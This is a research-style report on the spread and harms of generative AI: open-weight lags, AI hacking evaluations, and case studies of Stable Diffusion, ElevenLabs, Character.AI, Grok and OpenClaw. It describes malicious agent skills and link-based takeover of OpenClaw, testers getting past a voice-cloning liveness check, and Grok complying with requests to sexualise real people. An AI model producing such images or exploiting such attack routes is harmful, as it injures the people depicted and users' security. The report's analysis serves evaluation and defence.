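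In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, reported on a single dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and found that 2,978 broke UK law. Most of these were realistic enough to be treated like photographs under the law. The charity did not attribute every image to a particular model, so the count may include images made with models other than Stable Diffusion. It found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

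The training data also contained abuse material. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed links to such images in LAION's collection, from which Stable Diffusion's developers had drawn their data. LAION withdrew the collection, but this did not change models already trained on it.

People could make fake nudes before 2022 with photo editors and older AI tools, so some of this harm would have happened anyway. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what was already possible.

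### Version 2 and the users who stayed behind

Stability did not fully control even the first generation of the model. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 on its own. Stability asked Hugging Face to take down the files, then withdrew the request. A Stability executive said the company had been holding the model back to deal with concerns about misuse, including child abuse imagery.

Version 2.0 followed on 24 November, three months after the first public release. Stability trained it from scratch, using LAION's automatic detector to remove images that were likely to be sexual from the training data. A model trained on few images of nude bodies is bad at drawing them, and a home user cannot undo this as easily as switching off a filter.

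Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating living artists. In version 1, adding an artist's name to a prompt often gave a convincing copy of that artist's style. Mostaque said Stability had not deliberately removed artists' work. It had replaced the part of the model that interprets text, and the new part had learned weaker associations with many names.

Many users were angry, and some complained that the company had ruined the model. Two weeks later, Stability released version 2.1 with a less strict filter on the training data, but a large part of the community stayed with version 1, partly because the add-ons users had trained for it did not work with version 2. Thiel found that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images a year later. Hugging Face still lists about 69,000 downloads a month for version 1.1, the oldest public version, though automated systems may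 account for many of them.

Once the weights were public, Stability could change only what ran on its own servers and what it published next. It eventually stopped offering versions 1 and 2 through its API and never published the weights of version 1.6, which appeared around November 2023. The original weights were on the university group's pages, and thousands of people had copies. Runway deleted version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users uploaded it again under a different name.

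Removing the sexual images before the first release would probably have done more good than removing them three months later. Users could still have misused the model by fine-tuning it on such images themselves, but they would have had to do that work first, and the most popular starting point for explicit images would not have existed in the same form.

### The copyright suits

Getty Images, a company that licenses photographs, sued Stability in London in January 2023. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermark, and Stability admitted that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites in training.

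Getty dropped its claim that Stability had copied images during training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped a claim about particular output images after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Getty was left arguing that the weights themselves were an "infringing copy" that Stability had unlawfully brought into the UK.

The court rejected this argument in November 2025 but found limited trade mark infringement in the watermarks, as Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. For version 1, Stability was liable only where people had used the model through DreamStudio or its API, not for downloaded copies, because it had no control over them.

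A judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the meaning of "infringing copy" could matter for AI models and software generally (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, a developer could infringe UK copyright by distributing a model in the UK, even if it trained the model entirely abroad.

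Getty is also suing in the United States, where the location of the training is less of an obstacle. A group of artists sued Stability in California in January 2023, and in August 2024 a judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. More plaintiffs have joined since. Law360 reported in July 2026 that the photography company Evox Productions had accused Stability, Runway and the art website DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its car pictures (*Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

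Stability has since become less open about its training data. The documentation for versions 1 and 2 named the image datasets used to train them and warned about adult content. The High Court noted that the documentation for the later SDXL models does not explain how Stability trained them. The lawsuits give Stability an obvious motive to disclose less, though the court did not say they were the cause.

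### What became of the company

Stability grew from 50 employees to nearly 200 in the year after the release and hired Rombach and two of his co-authors. But it struggled to earn enough from models that anyone could download for free. Forbes reported that it had only $4 million left in October 2023 and was behind on its computing bills. In March 2024 Rombach and several colleagues left, and Mostaque resigned as chief executive. The researchers later founded Black Forest Labs, the startup that makes Flux.

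New investors and managers rescued Stability that summer. *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised another $76 million in August 2026 from a group that included Universal, Warner, Sony Music and the games company Electronic Arts. Large owners of copyrighted work now hold shares in a company that other copyright owners are still suing. Stability AI (2026) says it makes AI products for professionals in music, gaming and entertainment.

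## How fast does a new ability spread to other makers and to the public?

A company with a popular product can release a new AI ability to hundreds of millions of people in one day, but other developers usually need months to match it.

### ChatGPT's growth

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had a million users after five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. UBS estimated that TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. OpenAI later reported weekly users instead, with 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026.

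Google's Gemini app, which started as Bard in March 2023, had about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once in the month, so they understate ChatGPT's lead over Gemini. In May 2025, Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI, an assistant it had added to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people already used.

When a company adds a new ability to a product that already has many users, it doesn't have to build an audience for it first. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and in about a week more than 130 million people made 700 million images with it. In 2022, users of Stability AI's DreamStudio took about two months to make 170 million images.

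Open-weight models reach users through hosting companies, and users often don't know which model they are using. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily and probably care more than most about price, so the ranking overstates how popular open models are in general. Still, it suggests that a good open model can gain many users within weeks.

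### How researchers measure the open-weight lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag between closed and open-weight models using benchmark scores and release dates. If an open-weight model released on date D scores S on a benchmark, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, the lag is D − T.

Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. But GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. The lag measures the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, so it can be short even when the gap in ability is large, if the leading models have just improved sharply.

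Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the same rule to a different Artificial Analysis index, one designed to compare models from different years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was 175 days behind, although it was the best American open-weight model at the time.

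These lags end on the day the weights became public. Moonshot had already opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers of its own service in late October (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so people who only wanted to use the model waited about 11 days less.

These are also the lags at their shortest, because after a release the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind.

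### What the measurements show

Other researchers average over many models or test one kind of ability. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and lists several smaller comparisons of its own in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete half the time.

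Two groups have measured AI models' hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry reports Epoch AI's results in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Ability | Date of result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
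| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General, models that run on one consumer graphics card | August 2025 | up to 12 months |

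The general lag was no shorter in 2026 than in 2025, although Cloutier and colleagues found that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of language models. They distinguish three eras, the first of ever larger models, the second of models that reason before answering, and the third of agents. For each era, they measured how long open models took to match the closed model that started it, which is a fixed target. Epoch AI instead compares open models with the best closed model of the moment, which keeps improving. Followers may therefore copy each new method faster than the last and still remain four months behind, if the leaders also improve faster. The halving of catch-up time is a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on only three eras.

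Companies that keep their models closed also catch up with each other. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. That average includes a time when Chinese developers were much further behind. This is why it is longer than the four-month lag for open models, which covers only the period since January 2026, even though most of the best open models are Chinese.

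### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of benchmark. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 nearly matches OpenAI's Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal (88.3 to 88.8). On professional knowledge work, it trails Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points. If the Elo scale works as it does in chess, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Someone who used only the first test would conclude that the lag had almost disappeared.

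AISI measured different lags for GLM-5.2 on two kinds of hacking test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second kind uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the range result less because it has fewer ranges than short tasks and because it cannot tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

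Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, by training it on similar problems or choosing the version that scores best, which improves its score more than its usefulness. Leading companies do this too, but followers have a strong reason to, since a good score gets an unfamiliar model noticed. If tuning makes open models look better than they are, they should lag further behind on tests that developers have not seen or did not think worth preparing for. Some evidence supports this. FutureSearch notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind using less public benchmarks. AISI put it five months behind on its short hacking tasks. The seven-month lag on furniture assembly also fits, since few companies are likely to train for that. However, these tests also measure different abilities, so tuning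 may not be the main reason for the longer lags.

Lag estimates for single models are noisy even on a good index. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, more than eight months older, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two months older. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because an error in the scale would shift many models' scores together. Still, an average lag over several releases is more reliable than an estimate of 64 or 175 days from one model.

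These figures all leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The lag therefore measures how long the public waits for an open version of a product it can already use. The delay between a laboratory first developing an ability and an open-weight model having it is longer, but outsiders rarely know by how much.

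New abilities also take longer to reach people with ordinary hardware. Even compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, as much memory as about 44 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer card were a year or less behind the frontier, but that result is more than a year old and may no longer hold. A more recent comparison by Mozilla measures the gap in points rather than months. In September 2026 the best model for a single GPU was 23 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best for a single server was 10 points below. These smaller models matter more than Kimi K3 for misuse by individuals at home.

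### Why leaders stay ahead while others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an ability can become cheap for everyone without the leaders losing their advantage. Better chips and training methods let developers get more out of each dollar of computing. If this efficiency is E, a developer that spends I dollars has an effective budget of I × E.

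If an ability requires an effective budget of C, training a model with that ability costs C/E, where E is efficiency. This cost falls as E rises, so more developers can afford it each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. A rise in E also gives every developer more for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The developer with the largest budget can use the same improvements to build something nobody has built before.

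A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should reach the leader's present level once E has grown tenfold. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, this takes log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months. Falling chip prices would shorten this somewhat. The leader also progresses during that time and, if it has kept spending, will be ahead again.

Actual followers are much faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations and training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one-eleventh as many. At sixfold a year, a reduction that large should take 16 months. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, against 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and Kimi K2.5 did not quite match GPT-5's score, but neither seems enough to explain a difference of ten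 months.

Followers have advantages that the theory does not include. They know that the ability can be built, which saves them from spending money on dead ends. They can read published research and hire people who worked on the original. Some may also train their models on the leader's outputs.

According to the theory, the leading developers encounter a dangerous ability first, which gives them time to warn others and build defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown think that governments should use this time to prepare for the ability becoming widespread. But staying ahead does not always help. For example, once cloned voices are good enough to fool people, a leading laboratory's better voice model does not protect them unless someone uses it to build a detector or a warning system.

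### How much does distillation contribute?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, requires a large number of the stronger model's answers. Collecting them is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce them. The leading companies with closed models forbid customers to build competing models this way, but they can't easily tell a customer collecting training data from an ordinary heavy user.

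In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right about the chips, they are a competing explanation for Moonshot's speed, because a company with more computing power has less need to copy.

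The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's test results support the accusation of distillation. The model was close to the frontier on general benchmarks but far behind on hacking. One would expect this gap from distillation if closed services refuse most hacking requests, since their answers would then teach a copier little about hacking. But a company that had not trained its model much on hacking would get the same result.

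The timing suggests that distilling Claude Fable 5 was at most a small part of making Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough to fine-tune a model on another model's answers, but not to plan and carry out the main training run of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot could already have distilled earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged.

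Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to explain by distillation. It does about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's newest simulated attacks, but Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so Moonshot would have struggled to collect its outputs. Maier reports that Moonshot attributes the model's performance to using much more computing for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot has an obvious interest in saying so, but Llama 3.1 405B shows that a developer with enough computing of its own can get within 71 days of the frontier, and Meta has never faced a comparable accusation over that model.

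Distillation probably shortens the lag, but no one has measured by how much. Models from companies that credibly avoid distillation could provide some evidence. Amazon's Ergo is about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Distillation might explain that difference, or Moonshot might just be better at building models.

### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of how well it could hack. Adding the measured lags to that date gives a rough estimate of when an open-weight model will make equal hacking ability available without restrictions.

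A simple estimate based on the usual lag assumes that trailing models will close an unusually large gap as quickly as an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks and finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. If open models instead keep following the old trend at the usual distance, they will need about seven months on top of the usual lag to match it. AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict how quickly open models would repeat this jump.

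| Assumption | Months after 7 April 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General lag | 4 | August 2026 |
| AISI's hacking lag | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| Barry's hacking lag | 6 to 7 | October to November 2026 |
| AISI's hacking lag, with open models staying on the old trend | 11 to 14 | March to June 2027 |

The August forecast was wrong. Kimi K3, whose weights came out at the end of July, was the strongest candidate to fulfil it, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test in which it fell well short. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In The Last Ones, a 32-step test attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared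 with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August, also fell short of Mythos Preview. By Barry's measure, it was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview.

The next candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, just under seven months after the release of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview and is modestly better at hacking, so a model that equals it should be at least as good as Mythos Preview.

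Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. This is weaker evidence of a match than the headline suggests, because with so few attempts, either model could be considerably better than the other. The networks also had no human defenders, and neither model completed the most difficult one.

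The comparison also may not cover what made Mythos Preview unusual. Epoch AI found that Mythos's clearest advance was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Attacking a network also requires other skills, such as planning and moving from one machine to the next, so Kimi may match Mythos at attacking networks and still be worse at writing exploits. But someone with the weights could try to restore that ability with further training.

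An open-weight model roughly equal to Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks has probably existed since 4 November. That date is at the late end of the forecasts based on ordinary lags and four months before the earliest date in the pessimistic forecast. It is still unclear whether any open-weight model equals Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

Anthropic's restrictions therefore gave defenders about seven months. This is an example of an adaptation buffer, the time people have to prepare after an ability first appears and before it becomes widely available. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

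But attackers do not always need the best model. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was still half a year behind the frontier, but the buffer for that particular attack had already ended.

The next delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones has already begun. Martin reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed the network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

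## What harm has followed fast releases, and how much of it came from speed?

Much of the best-documented harm from generative AI has come from consumer products rather than from frontier abilities such as advanced hacking. Four cases stand out: ElevenLabs' voice cloning, Character.AI's companion chatbots, the image editor in xAI's Grok, and OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer.

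Harm that follows a fast release does not necessarily come from its speed. If a company would have launched the same product after another year of testing, or if people could have done the same damage with a competitor's tool, waiting would have changed little.

### ElevenLabs

The voice startup ElevenLabs opened its software to the public on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. Users could clone a voice from a short recording. On 29 January, members of the anonymous forum 4chan posted clips in which the voices of celebrities, including the actor Emma Watson, appeared to read out racist and other abusive material. Vice reported on the clips the next day.

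ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse and published some possible remedies, according to International Business Times: asking for payment details or full identification, having users read out a set text to prove that the voice was theirs, or checking every request by hand. By 1 February it had chosen something close to the mildest option. It had stopped free users from cloning voices, and it promised to ban abusive accounts and release a detector for AI-made audio, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

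No regulator seems to have acted on the 4chan clips, and nobody counted them. The first official action involving an ElevenLabs voice probably came on 22 January 2024, when New Hampshire's attorney general began investigating robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in the state's primary. The calls reached an estimated 5,000 to 25,000 people. The man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. ElevenLabs suspended the account.

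### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it. They then founded Character.AI and opened it to the public on 16 September 2022. Its users talk with fictional characters, sometimes for hours a day, and some come to treat a character as a friend or partner. The minimum age was 13 in most countries, and users only had to state their age.

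In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had died that February after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. More families sued later. The earliest death in these suits was that of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado in November 2023, but her parents did not sue until September 2025.

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced new protections, including a message that directs users to a suicide prevention line. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The first government action was probably an investigation by the Texas attorney general in December 2024.

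The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a judge declined to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and said that fewer than 10% were minors, based on the ages users gave. Up to two million minors may therefore have used it each month. The lawsuits cover only a handful of them, and nobody knows how many others the service harmed or helped.

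### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI startup, which is now part of SpaceX. It has an account on Musk's social network X, where it publicly answers anyone's requests. By 24 December 2025, X had added a button for editing any image on the site with Grok. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that people who had posted pictures could not opt out.

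Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. More than half contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's output then rose from about 312,000 images in nine days to over 4.4 million in the next nine. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

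The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It judged 65% of them to be sexualised, and from that estimated a total of about three million for the whole period. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at the users' requests. The total therefore includes pictures of people who do not exist.

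The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, about one in 200, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because it found so few, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 by chance alone, and classification errors would widen that range.

India's technology ministry sent X a notice on 2 January (News On AIR, *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X*, 2026). By the end of that day, Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026). X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and about six days later it stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account still dressed women in leotards and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images. In June,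 an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women (International Business Times UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico sued both the companies and Musk himself on 1 December (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). The company told the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent", that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who make such images should be prosecuted (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January and had reached no provisional finding by its October update (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*,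 2026).

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their own computers, where it can read files, send messages and run programs. It usually relies on a language model that the user rents from another company. The programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Although it was a free hobby project, it spread like a startup's product. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026.

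When OpenClaw became popular in late January, security researchers quickly found problems. Users can extend the agent with "skills", which are add-ons from a public directory. According to Tenable, the security company Koi found a few hundred malicious skills there. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a test skill that a researcher made look trustworthy by exploiting weaknesses in the directory. It recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Researchers also showed that an attacker could take over the agent if its user clicked a link to a malicious web page.

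The project fixed this last flaw in late January, a few days before the details became public. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports no confirmed widespread attacks that used it. In February the project began scanning skills for malware. Steinberger had warned that the software was unfinished and that most non-technical people should not install it. China's industry ministry issued a public warning on 5 February, one of the first official actions.

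The security company Securonix reports that outsiders could reach 40,214 copies of OpenClaw over the internet, and that 63% of the installations researchers observed were vulnerable. These figures measure exposure, and an exposed computer has not necessarily been attacked. Companies that collect such figures also sell protection against the danger.

### How long each step took

The table shows roughly how long after public launch each event happened. Harm is dated to when it happened, even if it became public later.

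| Product | Public launch | First known harm | Company's first remedy | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 23 January 2023 | 6 days | 9 days | 12 months |
| Character.AI | 16 September 2022 | 14 months | 25 months | 27 months |
| Grok's edit button | 24 December 2025 | 8 days or less | 15 days | 9 days |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 to 3 months |

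Abuse of ElevenLabs and Grok became known within days because the abusers posted the results publicly. Character.AI's conversations were private, so outsiders learned of the harm only when families found the chats and went to court. A company that waits for complaints before it acts will therefore tend to take longer to respond to harm that is harder to see.

India acted on Grok before X had changed anything, which is unusual. Its officials could see the images on X and did not have to ask the company for evidence.

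The launch dates of Grok's button and OpenClaw are somewhat misleading. X's mobile app had offered a similar editing function since at least April 2025, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). In May 2025 an investigation found that Grok was already answering requests such as "remove her clothes" and posting the results, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. X blocked such edits about eight months after that report. OpenClaw, by contrast, had few users before late January, and its problems came to light within days of it becoming popular.

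### What incident databases add

Four famous cases cannot show how often fast releases cause harm. Incident databases cover far more cases, but most databases rely on press reports. The AI Incident Database groups reports by incident, and one of its reports on ElevenLabs is a copy of The Verge's article. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose entries include AI-generated summaries of news stories.

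These summaries can be wrong. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million images in the campaign group's estimate as non-consensual, although the group had not checked for consent. The monitor also has a separate entry for the notice India sent to X, *Indian Government Orders X to Address AI-Generated Obscene Content on Grok* (OECD, 2026), so a count of entries would include the same affair at least twice.

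The databases are useful for finding and dating cases and seeing what kinds of harm occur. They cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they do not record how many products launched without incident or how many people used them. A rise in entries could mean more harm, more users or more journalists covering AI. Private harm is especially likely to be missing. For example, the Colorado girl's death could not have appeared in any database as an AI incident until her parents sued almost two years later.

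### Testing the safeguards directly

Testers can avoid some of these problems by trying to misuse several products in the same way. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six products for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025.

ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the testers to declare, by ticking a box or something similar, that they had the right to use the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing audio from a computer. Descript did best, asking for a recording of a specific consent statement, which an impostor would have to fake with another company's cloning tool. NBC Miami reports that a clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

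The test measured how easily someone can make a clone, not whether the company would catch them using it to deceive people. According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs replied that it screens customers and blocks clones of hundreds of public figures. The block may protect politicians and celebrities, but it doesn't cover an ordinary person whose voice a fraudster clones to call their relatives.

Reuters ran a newer test in January 2026, after X announced its restrictions on Grok. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

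Two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI in 2025 with accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours of conversation, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups campaign for stricter rules and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, the service had been public for almost three years by then, and its safeguards should have caught many of these exchanges.

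### What each product added to existing risk

To estimate a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what was already possible, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps. They had open-weight models in mind, but the same steps work for other releases:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
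2. Establish how large the risk is without the release.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could adapt their defences.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six cannot show that open models increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

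They also judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They reached that conclusion in February 2024, long before models could hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview, so it may no longer hold. For fake sexual images, they found that open models added considerable risk. Older tools had already produced many of these images, and one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000, but open models made it much easier for people without technical skills to target a specific person.

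The table applies steps two to four to the four products.

| Product | What people could already do | Existing defences | What the product added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Clone voices, usually with more effort or worse results | Calling back to check, fraud laws | Convincing clones in minutes, free at launch |
| Character.AI | Talk to other companion chatbots, such as Replika | Age limits, parental supervision | A huge choice of characters, many of them popular with teenagers |
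| Grok | Make fake nudes with specialised apps or open-weight models | Removal by websites, laws against abusive images | Free editing on a large social network, with the results posted in public |
| OpenClaw | Spread malware through downloads and browser extensions | App review, antivirus software, company IT rules | An agent with wide access to files and accounts, and a loosely checked directory of add-ons |

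ElevenLabs' product probably added to the risk of abuse at first, but that added risk shrank quickly. By May 2023, many voice-cloning services were free and the rest rarely cost more than $5 a month, according to the security company Recorded Future (2023). If ElevenLabs had withdrawn its product that spring, a determined abuser could have used another service, though the voice might have been less convincing.

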